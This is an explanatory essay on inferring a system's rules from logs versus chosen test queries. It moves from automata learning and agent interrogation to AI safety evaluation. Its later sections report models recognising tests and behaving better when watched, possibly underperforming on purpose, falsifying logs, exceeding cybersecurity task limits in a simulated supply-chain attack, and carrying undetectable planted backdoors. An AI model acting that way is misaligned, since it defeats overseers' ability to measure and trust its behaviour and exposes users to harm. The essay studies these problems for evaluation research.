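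A log that contains the right examples removes the difficulty. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) describes a characteristic sample, which is a set of examples that lets a particular learning program identify a particular system. Every ordinary automaton has a fairly small characteristic sample, and a merging program called RPNI can quickly recover the automaton from it. For the lamp, a single run of four presses is enough if the observer knows that it has at most three states. But nobody can tell from the log alone that it contains a characteristic sample, because the examples needed depend on the system they are trying to identify.

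### Choosing the sequences

Dana Angluin published the best-known active method, L*, in 1987. The tester must be able to restart the system, run any sequence of inputs and see the result. L* also needs a "teacher" who knows the system. Each time L* produces a complete hypothesis, the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a sequence whose result the hypothesis predicts incorrectly.

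L* first checks the lamp before any press, when the light is on, and after one press, when it is off, so the lamp must have at least two states. After two presses the light is on again, as it was at the start, so L* proposes the ordinary lamp. The teacher replies with a counterexample of three presses, after which the hypothesis predicts that the light will be off, but it is on.

In the version of L* that Zetzsche describes, the program then adds a column to its table for every ending of the counterexample, here one, two or three more presses:

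| Presses so far | Light now | After 1 more | After 2 more | After 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | on | off | on | on |
| **1** | off | on | on | on |
| **2** | on | on | on | on |
| **3** | on | on | on | on |

The rows for zero and two presses looked identical with only one column in the table. They now differ because one more press turns the light off after zero presses but leaves it on after two, so the lamp must have three states. The rows for two and three presses are the same in every column, so L* treats them as one state, which further presses don't change. The teacher confirms this hypothesis. In total, L* needed seven sequences, from zero presses to six, and two questions to the teacher.

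L* adds at least one state after each counterexample, so it can produce at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses about a system with n states. Its running time is therefore polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, rather than exponential, as it can be for Gold's problem.

Much of this efficiency comes from the teacher. Suppose a lamp has ten numbered buttons and lights up only after someone enters the right ten-digit code. A model of the lamp needs only about eleven states, one for each stage of entering the code. L*'s first hypothesis would be that the lamp never lights, and the teacher would have to reply with a counterexample that contains the code. Without a teacher, a tester might have to try ten billion codes.

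Zetzsche cites two proofs that the problem is general. Edward Moore showed that running individual sequences can't identify the right automaton in finite time, because the system might always have states that the tester hasn't reached. Angluin showed that a tester who knows the number of states can succeed, but that the number of sequences needed grows exponentially with the number of states in the worst case.

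Investigators of real systems have no teacher who knows the answer, so they run many more sequences and look for one on which the hypothesis fails. If 3,000 random sequences all match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the hypothesis is wrong on fewer than one in 1,000 sequences drawn the same way. These tests would almost certainly miss behaviour triggered only by a particular ten-digit code.

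### Trying it on real devices

In *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning*, Pferscher and Aichernig (2022) used active learning on six physical devices that communicate by Bluetooth Low Energy, a low-power wireless standard. They knew the published standard but not the software inside each device. They queried each device using another Bluetooth device that could send any message they wanted.

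L* requires a system that returns to its starting state on demand and always responds to the same sequence of inputs in the same way. The Bluetooth devices often did neither, so the researchers had to repeat queries and wait for answers. This, along with the size of the system, slowed the work considerably. The stage at which two devices exchange encryption keys was so erratic that the researchers studied it separately, and they learned it for only three of the six devices.

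The devices differed enough for the researchers to tell them apart by behaviour alone. Some departed from the standard, and one crashed after an unexpected sequence of messages. Pferscher and Aichernig point out that ordinary logs may not include unusual sequences, so a passive learner can only guess what would happen after them.

Active learning has a good record on such systems. *A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026) lists successful uses on bank cards, biometric passports and part of the lane-changing software of a self-driving car. It also describes a study of how several operating systems implement TCP, a basic internet protocol, which found that every implementation deviated from the standard.

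*Active vs. Passive* compared the two approaches on Bluetooth Low Energy and MQTT, a messaging protocol for small networked devices. The researchers used models that earlier work had learned from real systems, so they avoided the delays of physical devices and knew the right answer. Passive learning could recover a correct model from less data than active learning used. But with randomly generated data, it needed more than active learning, although the difference was smaller for small systems.

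These results are compatible. A characteristic sample contains only what the learner needs, while an active learner also uses queries to check its hypotheses. But only someone who already knows the system can put together such a sample, and random data contain a lot of repetition. Outsiders usually have neither a characteristic sample nor the means to make one, so the comparison with random data is more relevant to them.

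An outsider who can't query a system could still ask for better records. A fuzzer is a program that sends a system many unusual or malformed messages to find faults. According to *Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024), passive learning from a fuzzer's traces can approximate a system well, and much faster than active learning. The approximation may even be more detailed, because the traces include malformed messages that an active learner would not normally send. Its quality depends heavily on the fuzzer. Records of a developer's stress tests may therefore be more useful for reconstructing rules than a much larger log of ordinary use.

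These methods don't extend easily to chatbots. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of ten tokens. Pferscher and Aichernig handled a smaller version of this problem by sorting Bluetooth messages into a few kinds. A tester could similarly sort messages to a chatbot into ordinary questions, dangerous requests and claims to be a doctor, and then learn which sequences of these lead to a refusal. But the chatbot may respond differently to two dangerous requests because of their wording, or to the same request by chance. There may then be no simple automaton for the tester to find.

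### Interrogating an agent

An agent that carries out plans has rules about what must be true before it can take an action and what the action changes. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) presents the Agent Interrogation Algorithm for recovering such rules from outside. The user supplies a list of facts they understand, such as "the package is at the depot", and the agent supplies the names of its actions. The algorithm then gives the agent plans to carry out in a simulator, and the agent reports how many steps it completed and the final situation.

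For each pair of an action and a fact, the algorithm has to determine whether the fact must be true beforehand, must be false, or doesn't matter, and whether the action makes the fact true, makes it false, or leaves it unchanged. That gives nine combinations, but Verma and colleagues exclude two, because an action doesn't need to make a fact true when it already is, or false when it already is. Two actions and five facts make ten pairs, so there are 7¹⁰ possible sets of rules, or about 282 million.

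The algorithm starts with a blank set of rules and adds one detail at a time, leaving the rest open. Each detail has three candidates, and rejecting one also rejects every complete set of rules that contains it, so the algorithm doesn't have to go through the complete sets one by one.

Take the question of whether a package has to be at the truck's location before the agent can load it:

| Candidate rule | Package is there | Package is elsewhere |
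|---|---|---|
| **It must be there** | loads | fails |
| **It must not be there** | fails | loads |
| **It doesn't matter** | loads | loads |
| **What the agent does** | loads | fails |

The query with the package present eliminates "it must not be there", and the query with the package elsewhere points to "it must be there". A failure is harder to interpret than a success because the agent may have failed for a reason the algorithm hasn't checked yet, such as the truck being in the wrong place. After a failure, the algorithm finds a situation where the action works and checks the differences one at a time, much as the tester did with the red crate.

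Some useful plans look pointless, such as the paper's example in which the agent tries to load the same package twice. If the package still counted as being at the depot after the first loading, both steps would succeed. Only the first does, which shows that loading removes the package from the depot.

The algorithm looks for a plan on which two candidates disagree by setting up a separate planning problem. The goal is any situation in which one candidate predicts something the other doesn't, and ordinary planning software searches for a way to reach it. Verma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution exactly when such a plan exists. They also prove that the algorithm always finishes and returns rules that predict the same behaviour as the agent's own.

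They tested it on agents from ten standard planning problems, including these:

| Problem | Possible facts | Actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocksworld** (stacking blocks) | 9 | 4 | 48 |
| **Logistics** (delivering packages) | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| **Rovers** (exploring a planet) | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| **Freecell** (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 535 |

Logistics allows about 10⁹¹ sets of rules by the same count as before. Sixty-eight yes-or-no answers could not distinguish that many, but each response describes the whole resulting situation and can settle several details at once. The number of queries grew far more slowly than the number of possible rules, though Freecell took over two seconds of computing per query, while the others took a few hundredths of a second or less.

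Verma and colleagues compared their method with FAMA, a program that learns rules from recorded traces. They gave FAMA random traces of three actions each, as long as the longest plans their own algorithm used. FAMA sometimes came close to the right rules sooner, but its accuracy then kept going up and down as more traces arrived, so a user would not have known when to stop. When the traces didn't cover everything the agent could do, FAMA added false conditions, such as requiring a crate to be blue.

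The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the choice of data, because the two programs also work differently. FAMA can't represent a rule that requires something to be false, so no set of traces would have let it learn the correct rules for one of the problems. On two others it ran out of memory. A cleaner experiment would have given FAMA the traces that the Agent Interrogation Algorithm chose. If FAMA's accuracy had then become stable, the difference would have come from the data.

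### Assumptions, and agents that change

The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right rules only under strong assumptions. The agent must always behave the same way in the same situation, the tester must be able to observe the whole situation, and somebody must supply an accurate simulator. Each rule must also be a list of conditions that all have to hold, so the guarantee doesn't cover a rule that requires either the truck or the van to be present.

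The user's list of facts has to cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour. If a robot drops crates whose serial numbers end in 777 and the list doesn't mention serial numbers, no candidate rule can be right. A tester would notice the problem only if the simulator happened to contain such a crate. Otherwise the algorithm would finish normally and return a rule that was wrong for those crates.

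In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) dropped the assumption that an action always has the same result. In their example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. Their program has the agent carry out each plan several times. It works out which results are possible, then estimates the probability of each from how often it occurred. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing a result with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

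The 2023 method doesn't need a simulator if a tester can safely run the agent in the real world. It still requires a fully observable environment that changes only through the agent's actions, and a list of facts that describes that environment well. A warehouse robot is more likely to meet these conditions than an agent that browses the internet.

An agent's rules may also change after somebody has worked them out. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery until an update made it require a full charge. Its new log contains only successful collections with a full battery, which the old rules also allowed. The paper points out that watching an agent doesn't readily reveal what it can no longer do, because it may never be in a situation where the difference would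 show.

A tester can put the updated rover, half charged, next to a rock and tell it to collect a sample. Nayyar and colleagues' program uses the old rules and a few recent observations to identify which rules may have changed, then queries the agent about those. The work is proportional to how much has changed, so a small update takes much less work than starting again. If an agent that always takes the shortest route to its goal uses five steps where the old rules allowed three, it has probably lost the ability to do one of those three.

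### Language models as investigators

The methods so far search through a set of rules defined in advance. A language model can propose any rule it can put into words, which makes it attractive for systems that don't fit a tidy format. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models work out the rules of a black box from random examples and from examples they choose themselves. The main model tested was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

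The researchers used three kinds of black box. The first was a set of 100 short programs that turn a list of numbers into an output. The second was a set of 46 artificial languages, each with a rule for which strings of letters it allows. The third was an equation that values baskets of goods, and the model could learn only which of two baskets had the higher value. For the first two kinds, another version of GPT-4o marked the model's description of the rule out of ten.

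In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples. Its performance peaked at about 10 examples and then levelled off. For comparison, the researchers ran Bayesian programs, which update the probability of each candidate rule as examples arrive. These kept improving, and their lead over GPT-4o grew with more examples in all three tasks (p ≤ 0.002). However, the researchers had given the Bayesian programs an advantage by making sure that the true rule was among the candidates.

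Two people examined 20 of GPT-4o's bad failures in each task. For the short programs, 17 of the 20 were overcomplicated explanations. One program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o described it as sorting the list first. That explanation fails on the first example, where the third number is 5 and the third smallest is 51. For the equation, 16 of the 20 failures came from neglecting the data. For the languages, 8 failures were overcomplicated explanations, 11 came from neglecting the data and one fitted neither type.

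In the active condition, GPT-4o started with 10 random examples and could then make up to 50 queries. It did better than with random examples alone in all three tasks, and it kept improving with more queries. In one language, every string consists of some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. The model's first rule allowed different numbers of As and Bs. It tried ABBBCCCC, which the black box rejected, then found that AABBCCCC was acceptable and corrected the rule.

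For the languages, the random examples were all strings that the language allows, so no number of them could directly show that it forbids ABBBCCCC. Queries could also reveal forbidden strings, and part of the improvement may have come from seeing any rejections at all. A log of random strings marked "allowed" or "forbidden" would have been a fairer comparison.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether the chosen examples were better data in themselves. They gave one copy of GPT-4o the queries and answers that another had collected, and it did worse than the copy that chose the queries. The Bayesian programs didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's examples either. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did about as well with them as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than when it made its own queries.

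The researchers conclude that a model benefits partly from testing its own ideas. A query that settles one investigator's doubt may be useless to another with a different doubt, so an auditor who receives only the transcripts of someone else's tests may learn less than that person did. But the copy that made the queries also wrote an analysis of the data as it went, which the copy that received the queries did not see. This extra reasoning may account for some of the difference.

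How the model reasoned before its queries also affected the results. Geng and colleagues compared four approaches, with scores on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Before querying, the model ... | Programs | Languages | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **does no written reasoning** | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| **describes its current hypothesis** | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| **writes its hypothesis as Python code** | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
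| **analyses the data freely** | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

Free analysis worked best for programs and languages, but its scores were still low for such simple systems. Writing the hypothesis as code more than halved the score on the short programs.

The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. Even in 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, showed signs of continuing to learn from passive examples after the first few. This suggests that GPT-4o levelled off because of its own limitations, while the random examples still contained useful information.

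In a fourth task, though, GPT-4o did no better with queries it chose itself than with random examples. It had to work out what counts as a win in a board game, such as three stones in a column. For each query it had to set up a board, choose a move and predict the result. The researchers suspect this was too much to manage at once, so the model rarely tried the positions that would have revealed the rule.

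## When do chosen test queries mislead?

A test query shows how a system responds to a tester, who usually wants to know how it will respond to other users. The responses may differ if the model can distinguish testers from other users.

### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when its words or internals indicate that it has detected a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it classifies as real use, and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of a tester's scenarios as tests, the tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. If it also classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, users will encounter a rate of 4.75%, more than nine times as high.

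Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed conversations involving GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the same model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also had a model search GPT-5.2's reasoning for what OpenAI calls metagaming, meaning thoughts about how someone will grade or oversee the work:

| Source of the conversations | Copy called it a test | Reasoning contained metagaming |
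|---|---|---|
| **Real ChatGPT use** | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| **Tests for scheming** | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| **Tests for reward hacking** | 100% | 76.03% |
| **SWE-Bench (programming)** | 100% | 29.06% |
| **AIME (mathematics)** | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It often mistook real use for a test when people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. These percentages show what the model can recognise when asked. In 26.8% of the scheming tests and 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote without prompting that its alignment was being tested.

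A model can start saying that it is being tested without being trained to do so. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this had happened while it was training an earlier model, o3, to solve hard problems. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. The researchers also used two versions of one scenario, telling the model in the first that a high score would block its release and in the second that a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

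The problem has grown with newer models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote about being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, according to Transformer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Both thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) report that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), this model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

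Tests of ability may mislead too. OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model detected some of the tests and held back. That is a guess, and the two sets of tests may have measured different skills.

Counting how often a model writes about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it takes the test into account. In one scenario that pushed o3 to falsify a log, metagaming (reasoning about the test or its grading) fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of the problem-solving stage of training to 2.7% at release. Misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write about the grading. Newer models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When the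 reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. In 2025, Anthropic examined whether recognising tests changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by weakening the internal signals that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. The result may be different for a model that recognises tests more often.

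This problem affects logs of ordinary use much less. Real conversations contain few signs of a test, and if a model mistakes one for a test and behaves better, its users still get the better behaviour. But a model's behaviour may also depend on whether it infers that it is being monitored. OpenAI warns that a model working where privacy rules limit data storage might conclude that nobody will check its actions. If it behaved worse there, much of the misbehaviour would be missing from the log.

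Evaluation awareness mainly makes good results less reliable. A model that falsifies records in a test it has recognised has still shown it is willing to falsify records, and several of OpenAI's scenarios produced high rates of both metagaming and misconduct. But bad results can also mislead, because a model may correctly work out that it is in a test and wrongly conclude that the graders want it to obey a dangerous instruction.

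### Conditions the tester can't guess or set

A system may also behave well in a test because the test never creates the condition under which it fails. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much a tester can miss in this way. The calculation uses the probability ε that the condition arises in the test, the higher probability δ that it arises in real use, and the difference L in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between cases with and without the condition.

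Suppose first that the tester draws m inputs at random from a test collection. The probability that none of them meets the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the unsafe system has given exactly the answers a safe one would have given, so the tester can't tell which of the two it is. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two systems, any method of estimating the harm in real use has an average error of at least

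(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If the condition always causes harm and arises in 1 in 10,000 test inputs but 1 in 10 real ones, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 test inputs will contain it. The formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points when the true rate of harm is either 0 or 10%.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly in dry weather and sell to someone in a snowy region. This shows the danger of a fixed test collection, but a tester who chooses the conditions can drive in snow.

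Srivastava's second result covers testers who choose their queries, and it assumes that the harmful inputs have no pattern. Suppose a scrambling function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, with similar inputs getting unrelated numbers, and the system misbehaves whenever the number is below ε. Each new query then has probability ε of causing a failure, however the tester uses earlier results to choose it. In m queries the tester causes mε failures on average, so the chance of causing at least one is no more than mε. With 1,000 queries and ε at 1 in 10,000, that chance is at most 10%.

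The error that this proves is much smaller, however. It is at least

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this comes to about 0.00002, a thousandth of the earlier figure. The formula contains ε where the first one contained δ because a scrambled condition is, on average, as rare in real use as in the test. The result therefore shows only that an active tester can miss a rare failure.

The other assumptions are also demanding. The system must give no hint that it is unsafe until the condition holds. Srivastava also built the systems to be as hard to test as possible, and says the results don't imply that ordinary trained models work this way. Most known failures have a pattern. A model that gives bad advice about one drug will often give bad advice about similar drugs, so a tester can use the first failure to decide where to look next.

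A failure that is common in real use can escape a tester who chooses the queries only if someone knows how to cause it and the tester does not. Srivastava describes a system whose input has two parts and which misbehaves only when they match. Someone with a secret can compute the matching second part for any first part, so every input in real use could trigger the behaviour. A tester without the secret has to guess, and if each part has 100 binary digits, a guess succeeds about once in 10³⁰ tries. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to show that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of querying would find.

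Logs are useful for finding failures caused by a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If the condition appears in 1 in 10,000 test inputs but 1 in 10 log records, a tester needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it, while someone reading the log needs only 29 random records. However, the reader must be able to recognise the failure, which will already have affected users.

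Sometimes a tester knows which condition triggers a fault but can't create it. Suppose a shopping assistant invents stock levels whenever the shop's database is down for maintenance, which is 1% of the time. Three hundred queries spread over a year would probably include at least one during maintenance, but three hundred in one afternoon would most likely all miss it, however well the tester wrote them. The shop could create the condition in a minute by switching off a copy of the database.

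### How often a failure happens

A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but the proportion of attacks that succeed, like a score from Petri, depends on which attacks the tester tried. Two tests of whether models stay within the limits of a cybersecurity task show how far such proportions can differ. OpenAI based one on the attack on Hugging Face. Financial Express reports the results of the other, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often a model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.

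| Went beyond the task's limits | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's test** | 48% | 0% |
| **AISI's simulated attack** | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row alone makes Astra look far safer, while the second alone favours Sol. Neither row gives a failure rate in ordinary use. Wording also mattered, as Astra attacked much less often when AISI told it that anything not specifically listed was off limits.

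A collection of difficult queries may not even show whether a behaviour is becoming more common. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, about as many as guessing would. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it correctly in 12.

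Chosen test prompts may mislead partly because of how developers collect them. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 1 in 1,000 conversations, but mostly in different ones. The developer collects 100 prompts on which the old model failed, and the new model fails on 20 of them. The new model looks five times as safe because the collection leaves out nearly all the prompts on which only the new model fails.

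Importance weighting can sometimes recover the true rate, but often nobody needs to know that rate. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a biological weapon even once, the developer has enough reason to fix the safeguard before finding out how many people would ask for them.

### Describing a situation and being in one

Many safety tests present a model with a situation and a question about what it would do. TrustLLM, a widely used collection of tests, includes a scenario in which the model is babysitting and can either keep the child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Picking the right answer shows that the model can identify which answer people approve of.

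Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare such tests with personality questionnaires. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way. A questionnaire for models would have to meet two similar conditions. The answers must predict what the model does when software lets it act, and its behaviour in some situations must predict its behaviour in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that test designers usually assume the first condition holds without checking it.

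There are several reasons to doubt that a model's answers to a questionnaire show how it would act as an agent. A questionnaire leaves out the clutter of real work and offers only two or three answers, while an agent with a keyboard and mouse could in principle do anything a remote worker can. An agent also sees the results of each action before it chooses the next. Finally, a model asked what it would do has to predict its own behaviour, and its answer may be inaccurate or dishonest.

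In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its written reasoning but then went beyond them. If AISI had only described the task and asked which targets were allowed, the model would probably have answered correctly without revealing this behaviour.

The criticism applies to one kind of query, the questionnaire, and a tester can avoid it by giving the agent tools and a task and watching what it does. Questionnaires are still useful as a quick first check. A model that chooses the option that kills the child needs attention, whatever it would do with a real child. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also accept questionnaires as tests of whether a model can predict people's moral judgments.

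### A different version from the one people use

Testers often work with a version of the system that the public never gets. OpenAI measured the 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the released product's safeguards switched off. Its *Path to Astra* results on finding security flaws come from a configuration called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI distinguishes from the default one. These choices make sense for finding out what a model could do without its safeguards, but the results don't show what an ordinary customer would experience.

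The amount of reasoning a model does can also differ between testing and use. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest. The safety results may therefore not apply to someone who uses the highest setting, although the capability results do.

The software around a model can greatly change its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software made specially for it, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A safety score could depend on the software just as much.

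A developer may also change the product after the test. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse, so the early results no longer described them. Someone has to test whether such a change works. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly check the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks.

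A tester who used an earlier version can repeat a sample of the tests on the released product through an ordinary customer account. If the answers match, the earlier results probably still apply, and if they differ, the tester knows which results to distrust. A log of the product's use doesn't need this check, as long as each record states the version.

### Tests that do harm, and tests that the rules forbid

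Querying an agent can do damage that reading a log can't, because the query may start a chain of real actions. The attack on Hugging Face began as a test. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

A test can also produce dangerous knowledge. While OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-6 Astra exploits known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, the model discovered and used two unreported flaws. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, in tests by the security firm Irregular, found flaws including one that would let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Such findings help the people who maintain the software, but until they fix the flaws, attackers could use the test's records to exploit them.

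AISI isolated its supply-chain scenarios by simulating every tool, so the model could not reach a real network or project. Isolation makes a test safer, but a crude simulation also makes it easier to recognise, which can make the results less informative.

Outside testers may not have permission to run a test. The provider's terms of service may forbid automated bulk queries or attempts to get round safeguards. A tester who tries to defeat a safeguard to see whether it works could lose the account or face a legal claim. This is difficult for the provider too, because a careful researcher and an attacker can send the same messages.

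Technical restrictions can have the same effect as a ban. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity requests for GPT-6.2, and acknowledged that they obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws. According to thezvi, at launch it planned to offer the version that refuses fewer of these requests only to a small, separately approved group. Researchers outside that group can test which requests the model refuses, but not what it could do if it answered them.

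A tester can ask for written permission before starting, and a developer that wants independent testing has little reason to refuse a clear, limited request. Without permission, a tester can still study conversations that users have agreed to make public, though these may come from older models.

### Replaying real conversations

Several of these problems arise because the tester invents the input. Replaying real ChatGPT conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues did, avoids this. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained metagaming in 0.076% of replays and 0.12% of real conversations.

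The replays' predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and were most useful when a rate changed a lot. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers chose a statistical test of whether replaying was more accurate overall than assuming that no rate would change. The test gave no evidence that it was (p = 0.66).

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period of service. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay software. They then used the same software with conversations from GPT-5.2's period to measure the effect of older conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the software. Without the software errors, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging,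 because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will ask in future.

A replay covers only part of what users do. OpenAI left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed it to use their data. The new model wrote only one reply in each conversation, so the results don't show how a user would have responded to that reply. Old conversations also contain few requests for abilities that only the new model has, so a tester has to invent some.

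Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

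A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then given one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice the difference, but this is good evidence that a test can be safe without being obvious.

OpenAI later used the approach on GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. This is compatible with AISI's finding that Astra attacked more often, because OpenAI's employees presumably seldom give Codex the kind of task that AISI designed. Astra could be safer in their daily work and more dangerous in a cyberattack.

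The WildChat conversations that outsiders can replay date from 2023 and 2024, when users shared them in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues' predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private data and 2.44 with WildChat. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. An outsider could reasonably use these results to decide what to test next, but not to rank two similar models.

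### Changing one detail of a real case

A replay also lets a tester investigate causes. In the log of 2,000 tasks, an analyst could separate the effect of failed tools from that of long tasks only because the log recorded task length. A replay doesn't depend on such information. A tester could take 500 long tasks in which a tool failed, cut off each record just after the error message, and make a copy with a normal result in place of the error. The tester would then have the model continue both versions.

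If the model then gives 150 false reports after errors and about 150 after normal results, the errors make no difference, but if it gives only 40 after normal results, the errors make false reports more likely. Everything before the edited message is the same in both versions, so neither task length nor any other feature the analyst forgot to record can explain the gap.

Testers can use the same method to measure the effect of being watched. They add a sentence to half of the copies stating that the company stores no record of the conversation. If the model behaves worse in those copies, its good behaviour elsewhere depends partly on the apparent possibility that someone may check.

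An edit can contradict the rest of the conversation. If the user complained about a broken tool three messages earlier, a sudden normal result makes no sense, and the model may detect the inconsistency. The tester should drop such cases or edit the earlier message as well. The method also requires both the records and permission to query the model, and most outsiders have at most one of these.

### Tests built from what the log shows

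A tester can also use a log to decide which tests to write. If the log shows that the bookkeeper sent the agent 20 foreign invoices a month in spring and none in autumn, the tester can't tell whether the agent still handles them badly. The tester could find out directly by sending it 100 invented foreign invoices.

Serious incidents are another source of test queries, as with OpenAI's test based on Hugging Face. A realistic scenario that has already caused harm is clearly worth testing, but such tests lose value once developers start using them to improve models. OpenAI points out that developers who turn every misdeed they catch into a test may end up favouring models that misbehave only where nobody catches them.

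It therefore matters whether a developer wrote a test before or after it finished training the model. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how one of them related to the training and the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. An outside tester can write new scenarios from incidents that came to light after training ended, since the training cannot have included them.
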